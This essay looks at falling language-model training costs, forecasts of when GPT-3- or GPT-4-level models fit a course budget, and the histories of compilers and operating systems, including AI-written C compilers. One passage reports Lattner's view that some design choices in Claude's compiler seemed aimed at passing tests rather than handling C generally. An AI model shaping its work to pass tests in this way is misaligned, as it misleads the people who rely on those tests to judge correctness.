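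Budgeting for some failures is still sensible, because even a proven recipe can go wrong at a new size. Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs as they happen, reused the data mixture and most of the settings from its 8-billion-parameter model to train a 32-billion-parameter one. Most of the recipe worked at the larger size, but between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps the loss became unstable and the team had to change the recipe mid-run. A class that copies a recipe exactly, at the same size and on the same hardware, runs much less risk of this.

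The marginal price also understates the cost for a class that needs text the public datasets don't include. A course in Chennai could train an English model on nanochat's recipe for $40 to $73 a student. Before Agaram, a comparable Tamil model would have needed months of scanning, filtering and reading. Kumaresan and colleagues have published their model and a detailed account of how they made it, so the next Tamil project should be cheaper. The account doesn't replace a ready-made collection of text, though.

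For a company trying to build a frontier model, the marginal price of a training run is almost irrelevant. The leading companies don't publish their best recipes or their filtered data, so a newcomer has to develop its own. It usually trains its largest model only once, so it can't spread the cost of this research over several runs. It can recover that money only from customers, who will compare its model with the best ones on sale.

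## How soon could stronger models come within a course budget?

If training costs keep falling 2.5-fold a year, as they have for GPT-2, a class with $10,000 could train a model that matches the original GPT-4 in a little over four years. If only hardware improves, that would take almost twelve years. Models that cost a few thousand dollars to train already beat GPT-3 at answering exam questions and writing short programs, but they are still well behind it on some tests of common sense.

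### The formula

If a cost falls by the same factor every year, the time it takes to reach a budget is

years = ln(present cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(annual factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A run that costs $100,000 today and gets 2.5 times cheaper each year reaches $10,000 after ln(10) ÷ ln(2.5), or 2.5 years.

The annual factor is the product of two parts. If the price of a unit of computation falls by a factor of 1.4 in a year and better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.6, the cost falls by a factor of 2.24.

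An error in the present cost has a limited effect on the wait. If the true cost is twice the published one, the wait grows by about nine months at an annual factor of 2.5. The choice of budget matters more, since lowering it from $10,000 to $1,000 adds 2.5 years at that rate. The annual factor matters most and is also the least certain input. Lowering it from 2.5 to 1.4 makes every wait 2.7 times as long. The formula also assumes that the factor stays constant, but it has changed a lot in the past.

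### Repeating a model or matching it

GPT-3's training took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the same computation would take about 220,000 GPU-hours and cost $660,000 at $3 an hour. Because the amount of arithmetic is fixed, better training methods could lower this price only by making fuller use of the chips. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, the price would fall to $10,000 in 12.5 years.

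A class would not need to repeat that computation if a smaller one gave an equally good model. Alibaba trained Qwen2-1.5B, the good 2024 model used as a target earlier, on 7 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024). That works out to 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $130,000 on the same H100s. Luo and colleagues beat its average score with about a sixth of the computation, for $4,370 on their own cards or roughly $12,000 on rented ones.

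### GPT-3 against a $4,370 model

The table compares GPT-3 with Qwen2-1.5B and the two versions of Puro-2B. All scores are percentages. Each model was given some solved examples first, except GPT-3 on HumanEval.

| Test | GPT-3 (2020) | Qwen2-1.5B | Puro-2B, $4,370 | Puro-2B, $6,890 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0 | 27.4 | 20.7 | 31.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 51.5 | 69.8 | 66.8 | 74.2 |
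| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 70.1 | 83.8 | 84.7 | 86.1 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 43.9 | 56.4 | 54.8 | 57.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 76.4 | 71.9 | 77.3 | 76.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 82.8 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 75.5 |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 79.3 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 63.2 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 77.7 | 59.7 | 59.9 | 60.6 |

The $4,370 model clearly beats GPT-3 on the first four tests and is level with it on BoolQ. On WinoGrande it scores 59.9%, which is 18 points behind GPT-3 and not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

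Some of these differences come from how the researchers asked the questions. Luo and colleagues tried two question formats on tests that allow both and kept each model's better score. OpenAI had GPT-3 rate the text of each possible answer, which is usually harder on ARC than choosing a letter. The format can change scores greatly. Alibaba measured only 68.9% on ARC-Challenge for Qwen2-72B, slightly less than Luo and colleagues measured for Qwen2-1.5B, although Qwen2-72B is 48 times the size. GPT-3's lower score in school science may therefore be mostly due to question format.

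Format also explains part of GPT-3's lead on common-sense tests. Alibaba measured Qwen2-1.5B at 66.6% on HellaSwag and 66.2% on WinoGrande, six or seven points higher than in the table, but GPT-3 still leads by more than 11 points on both.

Spending more on a small model doesn't easily close that gap. SmolLM3-3B would cost an estimated $719,000 to train again, more than GPT-3's computation would cost today, yet it scored below GPT-3 on PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and scores on these tests seem to depend more on model size than exam scores do. A class can therefore already afford a model that is more useful than GPT-3 for homework problems, but not yet one that matches GPT-3 on everything.

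### What it costs to match GPT-4

OpenAI has never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost around $42 million on H100s at the same speed and price as before. A year or two later, two open-weight models came close to GPT-4's 2023 scores with about a sixth of that compute.

| Test | GPT-4 (2023) | Qwen2-72B (2024) | DeepSeek-V3, pretrained (2024) | Puro-2B, $6,890 |
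|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 57.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.0 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 59.7 |
| HumanEval | 67.0 | 64.6 | 65.2 | 31.1 |
| WinoGrande | 87.5 | 85.1 | 84.9 | 60.6 |
| HellaSwag | 95.3 | 87.6 | 88.9 | 63.2 |

DeepSeek-V3 scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on MMLU, within three points of it on three other tests, and six points lower on HellaSwag. DeepSeek puts the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. Puro-2B scores around 30 points below GPT-4 on every test, so a few thousand dollars is not enough to train a model close to GPT-4.

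The lowest newer figure is Magic's $500,000 for matching the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a successor to V3. Magic compared its model with V4 Pro only on text prediction, so the evidence that its model would match GPT-4's exam scores is indirect. That evidence is probably good enough for a rough projection, because V4 Pro should be at least as capable as V3. But no class could repeat this run today, whatever its budget, because Magic hasn't published the recipe.

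Small commercial models also caught up with GPT-4 quickly. Ho and colleagues place the original GPT-4 at 1.60 on their capability scale and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that OpenAI released in July 2024, at 1.66. OpenAI hasn't said what GPT-4o-mini cost to train.

### How many years?

The table gives the number of years until each target fits within a budget of $10,000 or $1,000. The years run from now, except for DeepSeek-V3, where they run from December 2024.

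| Target and starting cost | Budget | 1.4 a year | 2.5 a year | 3 a year | 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Qwen2-1.5B on rented chips, $12,000 | $10,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| | $1,000 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Repeat GPT-3's computation, $660,000 | $10,000 | 12.5 | – | – | – |
| | $1,000 | 19.3 | – | – | – |
| Match GPT-4, from Magic's $500,000 | $10,000 | 11.6 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
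| | $1,000 | 18.5 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Match GPT-4, from DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million | $10,000 | 18.8 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| | $1,000 | 25.7 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 3.7 |

The 1.4 column covers hardware improvements alone. Its rate is slightly below the 1.49 that chip buyers have seen since 2023 and far above the about 1.08 that H100 renters have seen. If methods stopped improving and suppliers didn't pass on their savings, a class that rents would wait even longer than this column shows.

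Nanochat's record up to January 2026 supports 2.5. It is the best-supported rate for a small model, though it rests on a single target.

Between DeepSeek-V3 and Magic's model, the price of training fell 11-fold in at most two years, or at least 3.3-fold a year, and the newer model is probably better. This supports a rate of about 3-fold a year. The comparison is reasonably fair because both prices cover only the final run, but it has only two data points, and one comes from a company advertising its own efficiency.

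A tenfold annual fall in price requires more optimistic assumptions. Ho and colleagues' central estimate, which is very uncertain, is that better methods give a sixfold gain each year. Multiplying that by a 1.49-fold annual gain from hardware gives about 9. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites published estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The record of small training runs contains no example of the price falling tenfold a year for several years.

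The middle two columns give three and a half to four years from Magic's price until a model matching GPT-4 can be trained for $10,000. Starting from DeepSeek's older price gives almost the same dates, between late 2030 and late 2031, which is mildly reassuring. Reaching $1,000 takes about two years longer.

### How well have earlier forecasts done?

In 2022 the company MosaicML put the price of training a model of GPT-3's quality at about $450,000. ARK Invest, an American investment firm, used that figure in its *Big Ideas 2023* report and predicted that the cost would fall 70% a year (a factor of 3.3), to $30 by 2030. At that rate, the cost would be about $3,600 in 2026.

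The forecast has been surprisingly accurate so far. Luo and colleagues trained a model for $4,370 that beats GPT-3 on exams and code. However, training it on rented hardware would cost about $12,000, and it does much worse than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Judged by the rental price and those two benchmarks, the forecast was too optimistic.

Forecasts for GPT-2 are easier to check because the target is clearer. In July 2024 Karpathy trained a full-size GPT-2 for $672, 1/64 of the estimated cost in 2019. The cost had fallen about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have been roughly $200 in January 2026, but Karpathy paid $73.

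In January he wrote in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* that even the new average of 2.5 was probably too low. By 4 March, switching to a different text collection, NVIDIA's ClimbMix, had cut the record to 2.02 hours, according to nanochat's leaderboard. The June record of 1.65 hours cost $40 at January rental prices, compared with about $52 expected at a rate of 2.5.

Higher rents then offset some of the saving. At November's median advertised price of $3.92 per hour for an H100, the 1.65-hour run costs $52, compared with the forecast of about $35 based on the 2.5-fold rate. A class that finds a cheaper supplier can still pay less than the forecast.

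An older estimate shows the same split between hardware and methods. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reported Karpathy's guess that training the 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 would cost about $2,000. That computation, 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, would still cost between $1,300 and $1,800 on H100s today, depending on the rental price. If the cost had fallen steadily by a factor of 1.4 each year, it would now be below $900.

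The cost of training the $20 model in the post's title fell much faster, because other people kept improving the method. The NanoGPT speedrun started from the same small design, and by March 2026 its contestants could reach their target loss for about 57 cents. At the 2.5-fold rate, the cost would have fallen from $20 to just under $4.

These cases suggest that forecasters have overestimated how fast rented computing gets cheaper and underestimated how much people can save once they compete on a fixed target. Ho and colleagues found a similar error when they extended the trend in frontier capability from September 2024. Their forecast for the following year was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models had just arrived. However, these cases are not fully representative, because popular targets such as GPT-2 attract hundreds of hours of free engineering. A projection for a target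 that nobody competes on could easily be too optimistic.

### What could slow the fall

**Stored facts.** A small model can learn to reason better, but it has limited room for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of the year a student contest started, which a model can't work out and has to store. Picking one year from about 500 plausible ones takes around 9 bits, and a better training recipe can't reduce that. Earlier experiments suggest that models can store two to four bits per parameter. Puro-2B therefore has room for at most 8 billion bits, or one gigabyte, and GPT-3 for up to 87 times as much.

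Li tested this with 1,400 questions, from well-known facts to very obscure ones. Among 93 open-weight models, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Among models of the same size, newer ones scored only 0.13 percentage points higher for each month that passed, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If knowledge had improved as fast as reasoning per parameter is supposed to, the rise would have been 1.29 points a month.

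This matters for GPT-3, which correctly answered 71% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, without looking anything up. None of Luo and colleagues' 15 tests requires a model to recall obscure facts, so their averages can't show whether Puro-2B would match GPT-3 on such questions. A class couldn't solve the problem by training a model of GPT-3's size either, because at $3 an hour, $10,000 would pay for only about 4.5 billion tokens of training, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion.

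A mixture-of-experts model might make stronger models somewhat more affordable. Li found that the total number of parameters in such a model predicts its knowledge better than the number it uses on each token. Training cost depends mostly on the number used on each token. However, the relationship between total parameters and knowledge is fairly loose, and the class would still need enough memory to hold all the parameters.

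Another option is to choose which facts to store. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models recall scholarly references better when the model is larger and when the topic appears more often in the training text. A law class could therefore train a small model that stores many facts about law and few about anything else. Letting the model look up facts would avoid most of the problem and is the obvious choice for a practical tool. The storage limit stops small models from storing as many facts as GPT-4, but they could still become good at mathematics or code.

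A shortage of good text doesn't yet limit the models a course can train, but it soon could. The $4,370 Puro-2B run used about 0.9 trillion tokens. If costs fell tenfold, a class that spent the same amount on a model of the same size would need about 9 trillion.

The extra text might not help much. When Alibaba's researchers relaxed their quality filter, their collection grew from 7 trillion tokens to 12 trillion, but the model they trained on it was not significantly better, and they went back to the smaller collection for their larger models. The best text is much scarcer, and the top slice of DCLM that Luo and colleagues kept held only 34 billion tokens. A class could repeat good text or have a stronger model write more, but both have limits, and the second costs money unless somebody shares the result.

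**Rents.** Rising rents reduce the annual factor. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.6 a year while rents rise 20% a year, the annual factor is 1.6 ÷ 1.2, or 1.33, and a $12,000 run takes more than eight years to reach $1,000 instead of less than three. Rents are unlikely to rise for that long, but a two-year shortage would be enough to ruin a forecast for a course that starts in 2028.

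### AI that improves training methods

AI systems that find better training methods could make training costs fall much faster, and nanochat may already have benefited from them. The code-summary site RepoPilot links the leaderboard's fifth and sixth entries to "autoresearch", in which an AI agent changes the training program, runs it and keeps the changes that work. Those entries cut the record training time from 2.02 hours to 1.65 hours, or by 18%. RepoPilot's summary is machine-written and doesn't show how much people contributed, so it is only weak evidence that AI produced the improvement.

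Barnett argues that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress just by being used, without another large training run. If so, the annual factor would grow, and the formula would overestimate the wait. For example, if Magic's $500,000 cost fell 2.5-fold in the first year, 5-fold in the second and 10-fold in the third, it would reach $10,000 after about 2.6 years instead of 4.3.

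For a class, the wait would shrink this much only if the new methods became public, as nanochat's did.

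## How did writing a compiler become a student project?

Between 1957 and 1971, writing a compiler went from a job that took IBM 18 man-years to an undergraduate assignment. Students could do it because methods for building compilers had been published by then, and because their compilers did much less than IBM's. The same may not happen to language models, because training one takes mostly machine time rather than the labour that goes into a compiler.

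### What a compiler does

A processor carries out simple instructions, such as fetching a number from memory or adding two numbers. A compiler translates programs written in a more convenient language into those instructions. Given the line "total = price + 3 * tax", it separates the names, numbers and symbols, works out that the multiplication comes first, and checks that the names stand for numbers. It then produces something like "fetch tax, multiply by 3, add price, store the result in total".

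Many translations of a program give the right answer, but some run much faster than others. Suppose a program goes through a table of numbers row by row, and the computer stores the table column by column as one long list. The simplest translation calculates each number's position from scratch, which takes a multiplication every time. A good programmer would notice that the next number in a row is always the same distance further along the list, and add that distance instead. A compiler that finds such shortcuts by itself is optimising the program.

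### Why FORTRAN took 18 man-years

In the early 1950s, nearly all programmers wrote individual machine instructions by hand. John Backus proposed the FORTRAN project to IBM in late 1953, and IBM's managers never asked him for a formal budget. The project was meant largely to save money on programming. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls that a computer centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer, and that debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three quarters of a centre's costs, and this share would grow as computers became cheaper.

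The FORTRAN team hoped to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes an early job in which a programmer took a one-day course and then wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The computer translated them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The programmer estimated that writing those instructions by hand might have taken three days and wouldn't have made the program noticeably faster.

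The hard part of creating FORTRAN was matching the speed of hand-written programs. Earlier systems for making programming easier had slowed computers by a factor of five or ten. Most computers then had no circuits for arithmetic on decimal numbers and spent most of their time doing it in software, so a little extra waste was hardly noticeable. IBM's new 704 had those circuits and did such arithmetic ten times faster, which made the waste noticeable. Backus feared that programmers would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran at only half the speed of hand-written ones.

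Most of the compiler's complexity came from this demand for speed. The 704 had only three index registers, which are small, fast stores for keeping track of positions in a table. The compiler translated each program as if the machine had unlimited index registers. It then simulated the program to estimate how often each part would run, and used the results to assign the three real registers so that values moved between them and memory as little as possible.

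The team hadn't planned those last two steps when it started. Around the end of 1954 it told customers the compiler would be ready in about six months, and it kept giving that estimate until it finished in April 1957.

The 18 man-years IBM spent on its compiler reflect the project's ambition as well as the difficulty of writing compilers. Alick Glennie wrote an early compiler, AUTOCODE, alone in 1952. Laning and Zierler at MIT had a compiler for ordinary algebra running by 1954, though its programs ran about ten times slower than hand-written ones.

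### Compilers in the classroom

On a mailing list about the history of Unix, Charles Sauer and a former Yale student who signs only as John recall compiler courses from 1971. At the University of Texas at Austin, Sauer's class wrote a compiler for part of the language Algol 60. They wrote it in Fortran, on punched cards, for a mainframe they shared with most other users. At Yale, Alan Perlis had students write compilers that translated part of the language APL into Basic. John, who was 17, thinks his was the only compiler in the class that worked. These are memories from decades later, but they suggest that students were already writing compilers for courses in 1971, though the work was not yet easy.

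In their 1986 textbook *Compilers: Principles, Techniques, and Tools*, Alfred Aho, Ravi Sethi and Jeffrey Ullman point out that the first FORTRAN compiler, built at IBM, took 18 staff-years, while students could by then write a substantial compiler in a one-semester course. They attribute the change to systematic techniques, good programming languages and environments, and software tools.

### What made it easier

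IBM's programmers had no general theory for working out the structure of a formula. They gave each operation a level number, using a separate rule for every pair of operation and symbol, and the computer carried out the operations in order of level.

Grammars replaced such lists of special rules. A grammar describes every valid program in a language through rules about how larger pieces consist of smaller ones. The designers of Algol 60 defined its structure this way, and in 1965 Donald Knuth showed how to turn a large class of grammars into parsers, the programs that find the structure of a text. Yacc, a tool from Bell Labs published in 1975, does the conversion automatically. A small grammar for arithmetic looks like this in Yacc:

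```
sum     : sum '+' product      { $$ = add($1, $3); }
        | product ;
product : product '*' NUMBER   { $$ = multiply($1, $3); }
        | NUMBER ;
```

The first line means that a sum can consist of a smaller sum, a plus sign and a product. Whenever the parser finds such a sum, it runs the code in braces. The code combines the first piece, $1, with the third, $3, and the result becomes the value of the whole sum.

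From these rules Yacc produces a table and a short loop that reads one symbol at a time. The loop keeps the pieces it has found so far on a stack. At each step it looks up in the table whether to add the next symbol to the stack or to apply a rule to the top few pieces. For the first rule, the generated code amounts to this:

```
result = add(stack[top-2], stack[top]);
top = top - 2;
stack[top] = result;
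```

When the parser has read "2 + 3" of "2 + 3 * 4", the stack holds a sum, a plus sign and a product, so the first rule would fit. But the next symbol is a multiplication sign, and for that case the table's entry is to keep reading. The parser therefore multiplies 3 by 4 before it adds 2. The student doesn't have to program the order of operations, because it follows from the grammar. The student can add subtraction by writing one more line. Lex, another Bell Labs tool from 1975, similarly generates the code that splits the text into names, numbers and symbols.

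Better programming languages also saved work. IBM's team had to write its compiler in assembly language, which closely follows the machine's own instructions, but the Texas students could write theirs in Fortran, the language IBM's compiler had introduced.

Students also start with a proven plan. *Introduction to Compilers and Language Design* (Thain, 2018) divides a semester's project into standard stages. Students write a scanner, which separates the symbols, and then a parser. They use the parser to build a tree that represents the program's structure, check the tree for errors and generate instructions from it. An assignment is due every few weeks, and Thain recommends at least 30 test programs for each stage. IBM's team, by contrast, added three of its compiler's six sections after the work had begun.

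Computers also became easier to access. In 1956 IBM's programmers rented hotel rooms near the computer, slept there a little during the day and debugged all night, when they could get the most time on it. A student with a laptop can now test a change in seconds.

Courses also set easier problems. The Texas compiler handled only part of Algol 60. The Yale compiler produced Basic, which another program translated into machine instructions. Thain's students compile B-Minor, a small teaching language, and Thain advises them not to worry at first about how fast the compiled programs run. Cytron (1994), in *SIGPLAN ’94 Compiler Construction Tutorial*, allows about five weeks for warm-up exercises and then eight or nine for the compiler, and leaves optimisation to a second course.

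### Which change mattered most?

A student who works on a compiler ten hours a week for 15 weeks spends 150 hours on it, about one working month. Eighteen man-years is 216 months, so the labour needed fell by a factor of about 200.

Leaving out optimisation probably explains a factor of 2 or 3. In Backus's history, at least six people worked on the four sections that existed largely to make the output fast, and five worked on the other two. Writing the compiler in a better language might explain a factor of 5 or 6. The programmer in the 1957 example finished in four hours instead of three days. That is weak evidence, and Backus and colleagues themselves warn that a single example chosen by a system's makers is rarely a good measure of its usefulness.

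These two changes leave a factor of roughly 12 to 22 for everything else. Students managed in 1971 without Lex and Yacc, which came out four years later. Cheap computers can't explain much of it either, since the Texas students still used punched cards on a shared mainframe. Most of the rest probably comes from knowledge of how to build a compiler, plus the choice of smaller languages. The effects overlap, so this split is rough, but published knowledge looks like the largest single cause.

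Tools mattered more later. According to Cytron, they had automated so much by 1994 that the runtime library, the ready-made routines that compiled programs call, took up a large part of the work. *Compilers*, course notes from East Carolina University, gives most of the credit to the theory that made these tools possible. It also quotes a popular belief that early compilers took 30 person-years even for simple languages, well above what the FORTRAN compiler took.

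### What stayed expensive

A compiler that companies can rely on is still a huge project. GCC, a free compiler that programmers use to build much of the world's software, has been in development since 1987. According to harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), thousands of people have contributed to it, and it has hundreds of optimisation steps and supports dozens of processor types. By a commonly quoted count, it had about 15 million lines of code in 2019, while a student's compiler might have a few thousand.

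Its main competitor is LLVM, which Chris Lattner started over the Christmas break in 2000 as a PhD student. *Build to Last* (Howard, 2025) lists Rust, Swift and the C++ compiler Clang among the systems that now depend on it. But making LLVM good enough for Apple and Google took many more people and years.

Optimisation is a large part of what students leave out. In harshanu.space's tests, GCC took 65 seconds to compile the database program SQLite without optimisation and more than seven minutes with it. The optimised program ran 1.7 times as fast. That speedup can justify the longer compile time because thousands of computers may run the same program for years.

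Large compilers also need constant repair, even those that students can download for free, such as GCC and LLVM. *LLVM-Bench* (July 2026) tested AI systems on 423 problems that users had reported in LLVM and found that current methods could solve only a limited share.

### Compilers written by AI

In February 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that it took two weeks and just under $20,000 in model use. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code, passed 99% of most test suites and could build a working version of the Linux operating system on three types of processor.

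The agents still relied on GCC, an earlier compiler. Compiling Linux was difficult because all 16 agents kept running into the same fault. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only the rest, so that each agent could look for faults in a different part. The new compiler also used GCC for some of the code that starts the computer, and the demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program.

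Lattner (2026), who has spent much of his career on compilers, studied the code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, he calls the experiment real progress and the compiler a "competent textbook implementation", like the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He found nothing new in its design. Some choices seemed intended to pass the tests rather than handle C programs in general, so he doubts the compiler would work well far beyond those tests.

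The compiler also had one of the problems that took IBM so much work in the 1950s. Carlini found that its fastest output was slower than GCC's with optimisation switched off. An analysis on harshanu.space found that the main cause was poor use of registers, because the compiled programs kept moving values to and from slower memory.

One of the 42 database operations in the SQLite test caused nearly all of the slowdown. The full test took more than two hours, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds GCC's unoptimised version took. Without that operation, SQLite was only around ten times slower. The operation itself ran about 158,000 times slower, which looks more like a specific fault than a general lack of optimisation.

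Jones's *An LLM generated C compiler* reports that the compiler handled correct programs well, but at least one of its optimisations did nothing and it was very poor at detecting mistakes in incorrect programs. A student who followed Thain's course would have spent a whole stage on checking programs for mistakes.

Later experiments were much cheaper. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents running on DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a C compiler in about five days for $44.38 in model fees. The compiler correctly handled all 220 programs in one test suite and 93 of 100 randomly generated programs. The other seven took too long, as they also did under Clang. Carlini's compiler cost about 450 times as much, but the two had different goals, and the cheaper one hasn't been shown to build Linux.

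In November, *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) described a much smaller compiler, closer in size to a course project. A single Claude agent wrote it, along with an assembler and a linker, in 6.2 hours of activity. The compiler can compile its own source code, and Monperrus used it to build a small operating system that the agent had also written. The human wrote no code, but set the goals and told the agent to continue when it stopped.

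| Compiler | Labour or price | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN, 1957 | 18 man-years | Six sections | Programs rivalled hand-written ones |
| Typical student project | About one month | A few thousand lines | Correct output for a small language |
| Carlini, February 2026 | Just under $20,000 | 100,000 lines | Builds Linux, but output is slow |
| Huang and colleagues, August 2026 | $44.38 | 219,676 lines | Passes 220 of 220 programs in one suite |
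| Monperrus, November 2026 | 6.2 hours of agent activity | 3,109 lines | Compiles itself and a small operating system |
| GCC | Thousands of contributors since 1987 | About 15 million lines | Fast output on dozens of processor types |

These experiments show how cheap it has become to apply what people already know, but not that an AI could have invented compilers so cheaply. Claude's training text included decades of compiler code and textbooks, and Lattner sees the influence of GCC and LLVM throughout the design of Claude's compiler.

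### Labour and machine time

Even for a student who knows exactly how to train a language model, nanochat's record run still costs $40 or more, whereas the computer time for writing a compiler costs almost nothing.

Universities also don't pay for their students' labour. *Making compiler construction projects relevant to core curriculums* describes a school in France where 300 students a year write a compiler. At one month each, that is 25 person-years of work a year, more than IBM spent on FORTRAN. Few of the students will get a job writing compilers, but most former students say this project taught them the most.

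Suppose each student in a class of 60 spends 150 hours on a compiler project. Even at $15 an hour, their work would cost $135,000. One nanochat run for each student costs $2,376 at January's rental price, less than a fiftieth as much. But the university doesn't pay for the students' time, while it does have to pay for the GPUs or find a sponsor, as Stanford did for CS336.

But knowledge reduces machine time as well. Better methods and data cut the computation needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 a year. The labour needed to write a compiler fell 200-fold in the 14 years between FORTRAN and the 1971 courses, which is also a factor of about 1.5 a year. Excluding the savings from leaving out optimisation, the factor was closer to 1.4. So far, knowledge has reduced the computation needed for training at least as quickly as it reduced the labour needed to write a compiler.

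This is a serious objection to treating the two cases as opposites. However, the GPT-2 figure includes the correction of a wasteful first attempt, and a model needs a certain number of parameters to store a given number of facts. Textbooks eliminated nearly all the labour that early compilers required, but better methods can only keep reducing the computation needed to train a model, not eliminate it.

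People also use less of whatever is expensive at the time. In the 1957 example, the FORTRAN compiler used six minutes of computer time to save almost three days of programming. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun instead spend hours of work to save less than a second of training.

Shrinking the project also does less harm to a compiler than to a language model. A student's compiler without optimisation still produces programs that give the right answers, only more slowly, so courses could shrink the project a great deal and still give students something that worked. A language model trained with too little computation answers just as quickly as a better one of the same size, but more of its answers are wrong.

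## How did operating systems and programming tools become free?

Teachers wrote small operating systems that a class could read and change within a term. The public got Linux, a large system that programmers and companies built together and let anyone copy. Small operating systems became cheap to write, but a system as large as Linux is still expensive to produce.

### What an operating system does

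An operating system lets many programs share one computer. Its core, the kernel, controls which program runs at each moment, gives each program its own part of the memory, and operates the disks, screens and networks for all of them. To read a file, a program makes a request called a system call. The processor then pauses the program and switches to the kernel, which checks that the program is allowed to read the file, finds the data on the disk, copies it into the program's memory and lets the program continue.

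A mistake in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, while a mistake in the kernel can stop the whole machine. Kernels are also hard to get right because so much happens at once. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) mentions several processors running kernel code at the same time, devices that interrupt at any moment, disks that write to memory on their own, and power cuts.

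### OS/360 and Unix

IBM wrote OS/360 in the 1960s for its System/360 mainframes. Frederick Brooks, who managed the project during its design phase, estimates in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that it took about 5,000 man-years between 1963 and 1966, with more than 1,000 people at the peak. That is nearly 280 times the labour of IBM's first FORTRAN compiler. At the programmers' salaries in one of Brooks's examples, $10,000 to $20,000 a year, wages alone would have come to $50–100 million. The system was late, used more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate.

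Unix began at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, which was withdrawing from Multics, another large, troubled operating system project. Ken Thompson, Dennis Ritchie and a few colleagues spent 1969 asking for a computer so they could write a replacement. Ritchie (1980), in *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System*, admits that they wanted too much money for too few people with too vague a plan. Thompson instead found a little-used PDP-7, which he first used to play a space game that cost about $75 per game on a bigger computer. The first Unix ran on the PDP-7. It supported two terminals, kept one program in memory at a time and couldn't create a directory while it was running.

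Unix later moved to a better machine, the PDP-11. In *UNIX Time-Sharing System* (1974), Ritchie and Thompson reported that the main software took less than two man-years of work and that the cheapest suitable hardware cost about $40,000. OS/360 took at least 2,500 times as much labour.

The two figures cover different work. IBM had to document OS/360 and make it work for outside customers on a range of machines. Brooks estimates that testing and documenting a program for general use triples the work, and that making it work as part of a larger system triples it again. Dividing OS/360's 5,000 man-years by nine to adjust for this leaves about 560, still 280 times the figure for Unix.

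Much of the remaining difference must come from what Unix didn't attempt. *The UNIX Time-sharing System* (Ritchie, 1977) lists its limitations. Unix couldn't guarantee a fast response to outside events, had no general way for programs to send each other messages, and made a program wait whenever it read or wrote data. Most versions let one user fill the disk and make the machine unusable for everybody. The file system couldn't always repair itself after a power dip, and the licence for outside users excluded maintenance. Software crashes were typically more than two weeks apart, which was acceptable in a research laboratory but wouldn't have been at a bank.

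Some users needed the missing features and added them at their own expense. By 1977 there were four important versions of Unix, and Ritchie describes a "vigorous effort" to combine them again.

Unix also did a lot with little code. A feature called a pipe feeds the output of one program into another, so users could build new tools from old ones. Bell Labs made most of a spelling checker by connecting three existing programs and a dictionary. One program split a document into words, another sorted them and removed duplicates, and the third printed those that weren't in the dictionary.

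Thompson and Ritchie had also learned from earlier systems that others had paid for. Ritchie calls Unix essentially a modern version of CTSS, which MIT had built more than fifteen years before. The two man-years don't include that experience, just as the $73 price of a nanochat run doesn't include the cost of filtering its training text.

Unix was a small system, so it isn't a counterexample to Brooks's argument that a small team of excellent programmers would be too slow to build a really big one.

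### From Lions's commentary to xv6

Universities could get Unix for almost nothing. A Dutch university's 1974 licence had a $150 administrative fee, according to Bell Labs' *Old licenses and prices*. John Lions of the University of New South Wales explained the source code line by line in a booklet for students, *UNIX 6th Edition Commentary* (1977). He had to restrict its circulation to people with a Unix licence, but Tanenbaum (2016) recalls that hundreds of universities were soon teaching from it.

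AT&T's lawyers ended this. According to Tanenbaum, the licence for the next version, in 1979, banned teaching the system to students or writing a book about it. A 1990 mailing-list post, *Lions commentary*, describes a slightly narrower rule: universities could no longer explain the code to anyone without a source licence. Under either rule, most students lost access to a system that had cost their universities a few hundred dollars at most. Many courses went back to theory or toy simulators.

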